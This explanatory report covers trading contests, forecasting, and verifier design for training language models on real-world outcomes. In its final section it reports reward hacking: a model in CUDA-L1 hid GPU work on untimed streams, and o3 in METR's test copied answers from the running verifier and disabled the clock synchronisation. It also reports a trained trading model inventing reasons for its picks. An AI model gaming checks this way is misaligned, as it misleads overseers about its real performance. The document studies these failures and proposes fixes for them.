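Published figures match for the two winners but differ for the four losers. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances posted by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and adds that the contest website showed even worse results. The other column comes from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

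| Model | Final balance posted by Azhang | Final balance from Protos' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

Whether Gemini or Grok ranked higher depends on which figures are right. The Protos figures match the percentages in Sina's later Chinese review of the contest, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

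The contest's end date mattered even more. Protos reports that on 27 October, a week before the close, both Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money. By the end, Qwen was up 22% and DeepSeek 5%.

A strategy would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to have an expected t-statistic of 2 over 17 days. In the forum discussion of Wiecki and colleagues' paper, one user quoted the trader Robert Carver, who wrote that even sophisticated institutions rarely keep the ratio above 1. Another countered that a large fund had stayed above 2 since 1990. Either way, Season 1 was too short to reliably detect any plausible level of skill. Nof1 also warns that early successes might be luck and that the rankings had varied between trial runs.

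The season gave better evidence about the models' habits, because each made thousands of decisions. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, and Qwen consistently took the largest positions, as they had in Nof1's trial runs. Gemini made 238 trades, while Claude made 38. A developer deciding whether to trust a model with money would want to know about these habits, even though they don't show whether the model can predict prices.

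Such habits also depend on the prompt. Nof1 found that small changes in its wording altered the models' behaviour. Several models misread a list of prices that ran from newest to oldest, even though the prompt stated the order. In early trials, the models made so many small trades that fees dominated the results, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions and introduced leverage. The final scores therefore reflect both the model and this prompt.

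Season 1.5 began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track the prices of American technology companies and the Nasdaq index. Each model started with $10,000 in each of four contests: one with ordinary rules, one with strict limits on losses, one in which the models could see their rivals' results, and one with high leverage. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the 32 accounts combined lost about a third of the money.

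The winner was Grok 4.20, a newer version of the model that had finished fourth or fifth in Season 1. Qwen, which won Season 1, did not win again. In the contest where models could see their rivals, Qwen traded 1,418 times, compared with 158 for Grok. Luck would tend to produce a different winner, but the assets, the rules and the version of Grok had changed too, so the result can't show that Season 1's ranking was meaningless.

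Grok gained 34.59% in that contest, its best result. It gained 12.11% over all four contests, so its other three accounts averaged only about 4.6%. Much of the 34.59% gain may come from picking the best of 32 results. If 32 traders had no skill and their results were independent, the best would still finish about two standard deviations above the average.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) introduced a live trading environment for language-model agents, and HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) announced an evaluation of models as independent currency traders. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, compared 11 public arenas. According to Business Standard, every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

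The fact that every arena had a winner is weak evidence of skill. If eight independent traders each have a 50% chance of profit, at least one will make money more than 99% of the time. The medians are more informative. If each arena's median were equally likely to be a profit or a loss, the chance of two or fewer profitable medians out of 11 would be about 3%. The true chance is higher because arenas that use similar models in the same months are not independent. Even so, the pattern suggests that most of these agents lose money, which trading costs could help explain.

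Moran thinks most of the experiments are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions, and that the agents might do better with a hedge fund's research and trading systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. He expects anyone who builds a successful one to keep quiet about it, so public contests may leave out the best agents.

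Nof1 plans a second full season with web search, more time for reasoning and a longer test. Sina reported in late November 2026 that the season had not started. Nof1 also plans to add comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding, which Season 1 lacked. Without these comparisons, nobody can separate beta, the part of a return that comes from the market's overall movement, from alpha, the part that comes from choosing well.

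### Why a profit leaderboard rewards risk-taking

Ranking models by profit favours large bets even when no model has any skill. Suppose six models all have an expected return of zero. Five trade cautiously, and their returns have a standard deviation of 5%, while the sixth takes large positions and has a standard deviation of 30%. The sixth finishes first about 42% of the time, compared with 17% if all six took equal risks. It finishes last just as often, but this carries no penalty in a contest that recognises only the winner. Qwen took the largest positions in Season 1 and won, although GPT-5 took much smaller ones and lost the most.

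People respond to this incentive too. The winner of Quantopian's first contest said in the forum discussion that he had searched the web for lists of the best-performing stocks in the backtest period, then written an algorithm that bought them. The algorithm did very well in the one-month contest, but its performance collapsed afterwards. He called the prize, the right to trade $100,000 of Quantopian's money, "risk-free gambling" because the company would bear any losses.

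Training on average profit creates a different problem, which compounding makes worse. Suppose a trade is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50% of the account. The average result is a 5% gain, so a model that maximises average profit will keep making the trade. After 20 trades, the average account has grown to 2.65 times its original size, but a typical account, with ten gains and ten losses, has shrunk by 89%. Only about a quarter of accounts are in profit, and a few very large gains raise the average. Most people who want a model to manage their savings would not want this, so a large proxy gap remains even when profit is measured exactly.

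Rewarding the Sharpe ratio removes some of the incentive to make larger bets, since they raise the risk along with the return. Nof1 showed each model its own Sharpe ratio for this reason, though the stated goal was still to maximise profit.

The Sharpe ratio can also mislead when losses are rare and huge. A strategy might earn 1% in 99 months out of 100 and lose everything in the other one. Its average return is slightly negative, but it has a 62% chance of going four years without a bad month, and its measured Sharpe ratio would then be enormous. Selling insurance against market crashes has roughly this pattern. The waiting times calculated earlier don't account for this, because they assume that the record already shows how bad losses can be. A longer contest helps only if it includes a crash. A model with enough money could also distort its score by moving the prices used to calculate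 it.

### Checking the reasons as well as the profit

Nof1 eventually aims to train agents on live markets, but this would be very slow. If each trade took ten days to score and each training step had to wait for the one before it, 100 steps would take more than two and a half years. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used past prices instead and tried to reduce the influence of luck by also checking the model's reasoning.

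They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to pick Chinese stocks. For each trading day from July 2024 to June 2025, it read a summary of the news and market data and chose a portfolio in one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. The market reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of a Chinese share index. Training used the group comparison described at the start of the report, with eight rollouts for each prompt.

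When the researchers trained the model on this market reward alone, the quality of its reasoning collapsed. Sun and colleagues explain that such a model tends to memorise stocks that did well during the training period, then invent reasons for choosing them.

Their remedy uses a second language model as a judge. A search program first finds the passages about each chosen stock, which cuts the text the judge reads from about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) to 10,000. The judge then scores whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the passages. The average of these three scores is a reasoning score s between 0 and 1.

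Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining s with the market reward r. One adds a fixed bonus, r + 2s. The other scales the market reward:

- if r is positive, the reward is r × (0.5 + s)
- if r is zero or negative, the reward is r × (2 − s)

A 4% gain therefore counts as 6% with perfect reasoning and 2% with none, while a 4% loss counts as −4% with perfect reasoning and −8% with none. Losses have a separate rule because multiplying the return by the reasoning score would let a model escape the penalty for a bad trade by reasoning badly. When the researchers tried this, the average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. They interpret the difference as a sign that the model was evading the penalty. But the model did not know which trades would lose when it wrote its reasons, so poorly supported trades may just have lost more often.

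The tests were backtests, not live trading, and used prices from July to October 2025 in China and the United States. The models had not been trained on the US market. The figures for Qwen3-8B are averages over five runs.

| Model | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Sharpe ratio, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 17.91% | 3.31 | – | 10.43% | 2.42 |
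| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 32.60% | 2.79 | 0.90 | 16.90% | 2.18 |
| Trained on market reward only | 37.62% | 3.03 | 0.44 | 12.63% | 1.71 |
| Trained with fixed bonus | 39.38% | 3.07 | 0.96 | 11.40% | 1.47 |
| Trained with scaled reward | 37.76% | 3.04 | 0.97 | 15.34% | 1.95 |

The reasoning check changed what the model wrote. In China, the rate of invented claims was 1.9% before training, 22.5% after training on market reward alone, and 0.12% after training with the scaled reward.

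The evidence that it improved the model's investing is much weaker. In China, the scaled reward and the market reward produced almost the same return. All the trained models earned more than the index, but none had a higher Sharpe ratio, so their extra return came with a more than proportionate increase in risk. In the United States, the untrained model did better on average than every trained version, though the results varied widely between runs. The version trained with the scaled reward came closest, which suggests that the reasoning check limited the damage from training on Chinese prices.

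Training the model five times shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but every run traded in the same four months. Over a period that short, even a Sharpe ratio of 3 gives a t-statistic of only about 1.7. Share prices also rose strongly in both countries, which would favour a model that had learned to pick riskier stocks.

The check can't remove luck from the reward either, because it only filters out profit without a supported argument. If a model gives well-supported reasons for a trade that succeeds for an unrelated reason, the judge will still give it a high score and the formula will increase its reward by up to half.

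The reasoning score also depends on a judge that the model might learn to fool, like the one that accepted gibberish in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of score to train the model and to report its improvement. They stopped training at a preset step, before the model had fully converged, to save computing costs, and they warn that with longer training it might learn subtle ways to get past the check.

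## Can a model be trained on forecasts that events later settle?

A developer can reward a model for predicting events without giving it a trading account. The model reads a question with a deadline, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by 30 June, and answers with a probability. Once the outcome is known, a formula called a scoring rule computes the reward from the probability and the outcome. The outcome can usually be found in a news report or an official announcement, so checking each forecast costs very little.

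### Why an honest probability earns the most

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score:

loss = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast has a loss of 0, and a model that always says 50% has a loss of 0.25. In training, a smaller loss means a larger reward.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. A model that says 0.7 loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A model that says 1.0 loses nothing 70% of the time and 1 the rest of the time, for an expected loss of 0.30. For any true chance q, the expected loss is

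q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if the honest probability is the single best answer. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Accuracy, the share of questions where the model favoured the right side, is not strictly proper because it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% alike.

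A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If the true chance of an event is 0.7, a model that forecasts 0.9 scores better than one that forecasts 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The second model's expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 84 independent questions of this kind. Nobody can rerun an election to average out the noise, so training has to average over many different questions.

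Group Relative Policy Optimization, the standard training algorithm, can undo the scoring rule's incentive. If two rollouts on this question forecast 0.9 and 0.7, the reward for 0.9 is 0.04 above the group's mean if the event happens and 0.16 below it if it doesn't. The average is −0.02, so training on these differences would discourage the 0.9 forecast. But the algorithm also divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns them into +1 and −1. The average becomes +0.4, and training encourages the overconfident forecast.

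Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis in *AlphaBet* to questions with more than two possible answers, where the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between answers.

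Even without the division, the model Turtel and colleagues trained began to mix Chinese and English and write broken sentences, because the Brier score measures only the accuracy of the final number. They added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced the problem.

A proper scoring rule can also encourage unhelpful caution. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a model open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and had it give an answer and a confidence level. When they trained the model on a version of the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a bonus for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

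### Replaying questions that have already settled

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using questions that have already settled. They collect thousands that settled after the model's training data ends, show the model only information from before each outcome, and score its forecasts immediately.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, automated the whole process. Their software took a collection of news articles published up to a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A second language model, with access to later news, decided each outcome and discarded the questions it could not settle confidently. This produced 5,120 training questions without human labelling.

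Replay stores the outcome as an answer, so like other solution-fixed verifiers, it can reward a model for finding the answer instead of working it out. But it doesn't limit how good a model can get in the same way, because a better forecaster earns a higher average reward even if nobody has forecast that well before.

### What training has improved

The experiments below used different questions, so their scores can't be compared across rows. Many of the questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, or Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability.

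| Model trained | Training questions | Test questions | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 10,000 from Polymarket and about 100,000 generated | 1,265 from Polymarket | Brier 0.215 → 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | 293 from Metaculus | Brier 0.247 → 0.179 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 generated | Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | Metaculus baseline score 38.6 → 45.8 (higher is better) |
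| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events, most at several dates | 230 events | Multi-option Brier 0.731 → 0.626 |

The first two rows are Turtel and colleagues' experiments from 2025 and 2026. In the first, the final score is for an average of seven forecasts. It was better than the 0.202 scored by OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, but worse than the 0.151 scored by Polymarket's own prices.

The third row comes from *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines about work by the forecasting start-up Mantic. On the Metaculus scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, almost half of the trained model's score. Mantic gave its model a research summary for each question. Training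 added 7 points when the model had these summaries and its forecasting tools, but only 3 when it had neither.

Ye and colleagues let the model do its own searching during training, so the reward could also improve its research. Their Brier score adds up the errors on every option, so the values are higher. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771, and the untrained model did only slightly better.

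A lower Brier score can come from better calibration or from a better sense of which events will happen. A calibrated model's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping forecasts by stated probability and averaging the gap between that probability and the actual frequency. In Turtel and colleagues' two experiments, this error fell from 0.089 to 0.062 and from 0.218 to 0.104.

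A forecaster can be well calibrated and still forecast poorly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Giving 10% to five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated on these 100 questions but more informative. This second forecast correctly receives the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

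Fitting a formula that adjusts the model's stated probabilities may also fix its calibration without retraining. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing this approach with retraining, using the same data and computing budget for both.

Such a formula could not explain all of the gains. After training, Ye and colleagues' model put the highest probability on the right answer 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, and both its accuracy and its calibration improved. Its calibration also improved on tests of science and general knowledge unrelated to forecasting.

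Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and report in *Do Your Own Research* that it finished ahead of every frontier model they tested. It scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, where lower is better, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. That difference is negligible on so few questions, and always answering 50% would have beaten both models. The clearer improvement was in calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

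The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had excluded any that were nearly settled according to market prices. They were still somewhat predictable, since the market's prices scored 0.189. When the models were given those prices, their scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, but none reliably beat the market. Afifi and colleagues therefore hid the prices during training so that the model could not earn its reward by copying them.

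### Simulated and real betting profits

Turtel and colleagues also calculated what their 2025 model would have earned by betting on each of the 1,265 test questions. It would have made $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. If the market's prices were right and the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14 up or down. The profit is therefore hard to explain by luck alone, but the $13 lead over o1 could be luck.

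Every model in the simulation made money, including the untrained one, even when it had to bet on every question, which makes it harder to attribute the profits to training. One possible reason is that the simulation assumed models could buy at the last quoted price, plus one cent for costs, when a real trader might not have been able to. Leaked information in the headlines would also have helped every model.

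Some forecasting companies report profits. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, FutureSearch's AI had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, another prediction market. A developer at the start-up Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. An account chosen for its high ranking is weak evidence of how well AI forecasters do on average. These profits also don't show that training on settled questions works, since most such systems add research tools and instructions to a general-purpose model.

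### When the search results contain the answer

A model that searches the web during a replay may find the outcome, and search engines' date filters don't reliably prevent this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the results for almost 400 settled questions. Even with the filter on, at least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had changed since their publication date, and others had links to newer stories beside the original article. With pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer, a model's Brier score improved from 0.24 to 0.10, a bigger gain than in any training run described above.

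Search results limited to old pages can still leak later information through their ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, because the search engine ranked old pages using what people came to care about later.

Leaked answers do more damage in training than in testing. A model that often sees them can learn to be nearly certain after reading one suggestive article, which will fail on questions that are still open. Chandak and colleagues found a related problem in their generated questions, over 40% of which contained the answer. Training on the uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting.

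To guard against search leaks, they replaced live search engines with a fixed archive of news and gave the model only articles published at least a month before each question's resolution date. Ye and colleagues also used an archive. Afifi and colleagues kept web search but blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check what was left.

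Filters still miss some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found leaked facts in 1.37% of them. If leaks were spread evenly, a model that read ten results would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one, though not every leaked fact gives away the answer.

Filters can also remove useful evidence. Afifi and colleagues published a rollout in which a model forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. After four steps, the filter had blocked both pages the model tried to open, and the newest article the model had found was from August 2024. The model eventually gave a probability of 20%. The meeting did not happen, so the forecast received a good score of 0.04 even though it was based on very little evidence.

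The recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when a search-based system decided how questions resolved, and note that Polymarket has settled some questions incorrectly.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

The choice of questions can leak information even if the search results don't. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a developer tests a model on that question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could already be known is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way.

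Questions generated from news have a different bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by picking up on such patterns.

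Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Turtel and colleagues had applied a similar rule to their 2025 test set, keeping only questions originally scheduled to close before they assembled it. Such rules remove questions that are in the set only because they settled early, but not questions that someone wrote after reading the answer.

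### Many questions, one election

Many of the answers to a thousand questions about American politics in 2025 depend on who won the 2024 presidential election, so the questions are not independent tests. A forecaster who thinks either candidate is equally likely to win should allow for both results, but assuming one winner gives a better chance of coming first, just as large bets give a better chance of topping a profit leaderboard. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers to "maximize my probability of winning", even at the expense of accuracy on individual questions.

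Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date each time, so that no single event decides the result. Asking about the same event on several dates does not achieve this, because one outcome settles all of those forecasts. Ye and colleagues created 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 training events in this way. The tasks taught the model to respond to new evidence but still contained only 1,028 outcomes.

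In training, correlated questions also let a model learn what happened instead of how to forecast. If it learns from one question who won the election, it can use that to answer another question dated months earlier. Turtel and colleagues went through their 2025 questions once, in date order, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting. But date order mainly trains the model to forecast a short way past the last outcome it learned. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so it is unclear how much the order matters in practice.

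### AI forecasters on live questions

Like live trading, live questions rule out leaked outcomes, and their writers can't choose them with hindsight. Live questions also test a model's research on the current web, with no filter removing useful pages. However, one season's questions can still be correlated because they depend on the same few events, and a model can still copy human forecasts it finds online.

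AI systems have improved quickly on these questions. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports early Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and about 0.122 for the best models, even when the models could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a simple extrapolation, made in 2025, that AI systems would match superforecasters around late 2026.

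The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Parity here means the difference was not statistically significant, so a small gap could remain.

Professional forecasters stayed ahead of AI for longer in Metaculus's comparisons. When it launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In its spring tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and the professionals still won. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the ten best bots between 13.2 and 18.9 points, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so the ranking among the bots is uncertain.

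An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. Having three AIs in the top five is stronger evidence of forecasting skill than the win alone, which could be due in large part to luck. Preseen, which came third in the spring Cup, did not make the top five.

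A high rank in the Cup can also overstate an entrant's skill, because most entrants answer few of the questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, within the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. *Telling the Future*, whose author works with Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches.

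These successes don't show how well training on settled questions works. Mantic's system beat most of the professionals in the autumn 2025 Cup using off-the-shelf models that Mantic had not trained for forecasting. A direct test would enter the same system twice, once with the training and once without it.

Developers can also train on live questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which a model researches open questions and receives its reward after they settle. This avoids leaked outcomes, but developers must again wait for results. By the time a 30-day question settles, other training may already have changed the model that made the forecast.

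Decision-makers often ask what will happen if they choose one policy over another, and good forecasts on ordinary questions may not answer that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Nothing settles that forecast if the Democrats lose, and even if they win, the market's later performance can't show what would have happened had they lost.

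## Can a real-world verifier be gamed?

A model can get an undeserved score in three ways. It can exploit an error in the check, tamper with the measurement channel, or score well on an accurate measurement that doesn't capture what people want. The low-drag body example shows how each could happen in a wind tunnel.

| Failure | Example in the wind tunnel | Effect of using a real measurement |
|---|---|---|
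| Exploiting an error in the check | The mounting strut shelters long bodies, so the model designs long ones | Errors in simulated airflow disappear, but errors in the instrument and the scoring rule remain |
| Tampering with the measurement channel | A model with access to the laboratory's computer lowers the recorded force | The channel now includes a physical sensor, which adds a place to tamper |
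| Satisfying an accurate measurement that misses the aim | The body has low drag in a headwind but high drag in crosswinds | The gap remains, and the real world can add new ways to exploit it |

Testing a model's output in the real world removes only the errors that come from modelling the world. A-Lab, for example, made real powders, but its disputed verdicts came from the rule for interpreting their X-ray patterns.

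Each failure needs a different fix. Recalibrating the force balance won't stop a model from editing the log, and securing the log won't help if drag was the wrong thing to measure. Whether a model can tamper with the balance also depends on its access. A model that only outputs a shape file can't, but one that runs commands or operates robots may be able to.

### Fooling a clock

The speed of a program is a physical quantity, and KernelBench measures it on a real graphics processor, or GPU. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained a language model with this speed as the reward. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, which can run side by side. The verifier timed only the main stream, and the model learned to put work in others. It did this in 82 of 250 programs, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. The researchers then made the timer wait for every stream.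 With this and other changes, they reported an average speed-up of 3.12-fold.

The clock was accurate, but the rule for when to stop it was flawed, and the model could exploit that rule without altering any part of the verifier.

OpenAI's o3 interfered with the verifier in a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast GPU program. Its code searched the running verifier for the correct answer, which the verifier had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the command that makes the clock wait for the GPU to finish, so the recorded time did not measure the program's speed.

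METR found reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

A developer can block o3's trick by having the model submit its program as a file and measuring it in a separate process that the program can't read or change. That process supplies new inputs, times the run and checks the results. This setup would not have stopped the programs in *CUDA-L1* from gaming the timing, because a secure clock with the same stopping rule would still miss work on the other streams.

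### A camera and an accidental radio

A verifier can also reward behaviour that only looks successful. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned from people who compared short video clips of its behaviour. It was supposed to grasp an object, but instead it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

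The robot was simulated, but a single real camera loses depth in the same way. A second camera at a right angle to the first would have exposed the trick. If each camera wrongly passes 5% of failed grasps and their errors are unrelated, only 0.25% get past both. Training would push the real rate higher, because it reinforces whatever fools both cameras. Fingers that touch the object without gripping it could look right from every angle. A sensor that weighs what the hand lifts would be a better second check than another camera, since it fails for different reasons.

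A result can be useless even when the measurement is correct. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The program changed the connections between transistors on a real circuit board, measured the output and kept the best designs.

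One successful circuit had become a radio receiver. It picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Its output did oscillate, so the measurement was accurate, but the circuit would have failed in a room without those computers.

A simulator would probably have prevented this, since few circuit simulators include stray radio waves from the next desk. Measuring a real circuit let the program exploit those waves, which its designers had not thought to exclude.

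Repeating the test in another room, or inside a metal box that blocks radio waves, would have exposed the receiver. Such repeats work best when they are blind, meaning the system being tested can't tell which run counts or when it is being checked. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the cars' software recognised the standard laboratory test and reduced pollution during it. The laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly. In 2014, researchers from West Virginia University used portable instruments to test two of the cars on ordinary roads, where one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

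Blind repeats cover only the conditions that someone thinks to vary. Bird and Layzell's circuit, for example, would have passed any number of blind tests in the original room.

### A temperature sensor in Paris

The best-documented recent case of suspected tampering with a real measurement involves people, not AI. In spring 2026, Polymarket offered bets on Paris's daily high temperature and settled them with readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. The readings jumped on two evenings in April. On 6 April, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), the reading rose about 4 °C in 12 minutes, to 22.5 °C, before returning to normal. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in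 12 minutes.

Bettors won $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports the second profit as $21,398 on a $119 bet, which would bring the total to about $35,000. Those odds implied about a 0.55% chance of the winning outcome.

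Several facts suggest tampering. No other weather station in the area recorded the spike, according to an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps cited by NPR. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies weather insurance at the airport, noted that humidity fell sharply at about the same time on 15 April. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so a heater near the sensor would cause such a drop. The winning bet was also 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account.

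Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026), it cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" and the sensor data.

The readings, the winning bets and the complaint are well established, but the method and the culprit are not. The hairdryer mentioned in many headlines comes from speculation on internet forums, where other users suggested a lighter. A winning bet doesn't prove that the bettor heated the sensor.

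The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May. *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, an announcement from France's gambling regulator (ANJ), says only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) reports that the regulator's concerns included wagers that people could manipulate. Polymarket says it is talking to the cybercrime unit, and it filed a challenge to the block in August. There seems to be no public report of a charge or conviction.

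The bets were easy to rig partly because they depended on the day's highest temperature, which a few minutes of heat can change. By contrast, a 5 °C spike lasting 12 minutes would raise the day's average by only about 0.04 °C. The sensor was also easy to reach, since Engadget reports that it stood by a public road.

On 19 April, Polymarket began settling the bets with readings from Paris-Le Bourget Airport instead. Ta Nea reports that Polymarket did not reverse the payouts, and quotes critics who object that the bets still depend on a single data provider. Someone could heat the new sensor in the same way.

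Using the median (middle value) of several stations would make this harder, though not impossible. Suppose three stations reach highs of 17.9, 18.4 and 19.1 °C, so the median is 18.4. Heating the coolest sensor to 22 °C moves the median to 19.1, which would change the winning bet if the bets are on whole degrees. A delayed audit would add protection with any number of stations. If Polymarket had held the money for a few days and compared the reading with nearby stations, it could have found the discrepancy before paying.

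Tampering by other people can also corrupt a model's reward, even if the model played no part in it. Several of the forecasting models described earlier learned from settled Polymarket questions. A model that gave the 15 April outcome a 0.5% chance would have had a Brier loss of 0.99, close to the worst possible, even though its forecast was probably sensible.

### When an agent can reach its own reward

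In a standard simulated environment, the program sends the reward straight to the agent, and nothing the agent does in the simulated world can change it on the way. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, point out that real feedback has no such protection, because the agent and whatever produces its feedback are parts of the same world. They express this as

observed feedback = c(state of the world, query, true feedback)

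Here the query is what the agent asks to have judged, and the "corruption function" c represents anything that can alter the feedback before the agent receives it. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that c changes nothing. In the Paris sensor example, a heater would be part of the state of the world, and c would change a true high of 18.8 °C to a recorded 21.9 °C.

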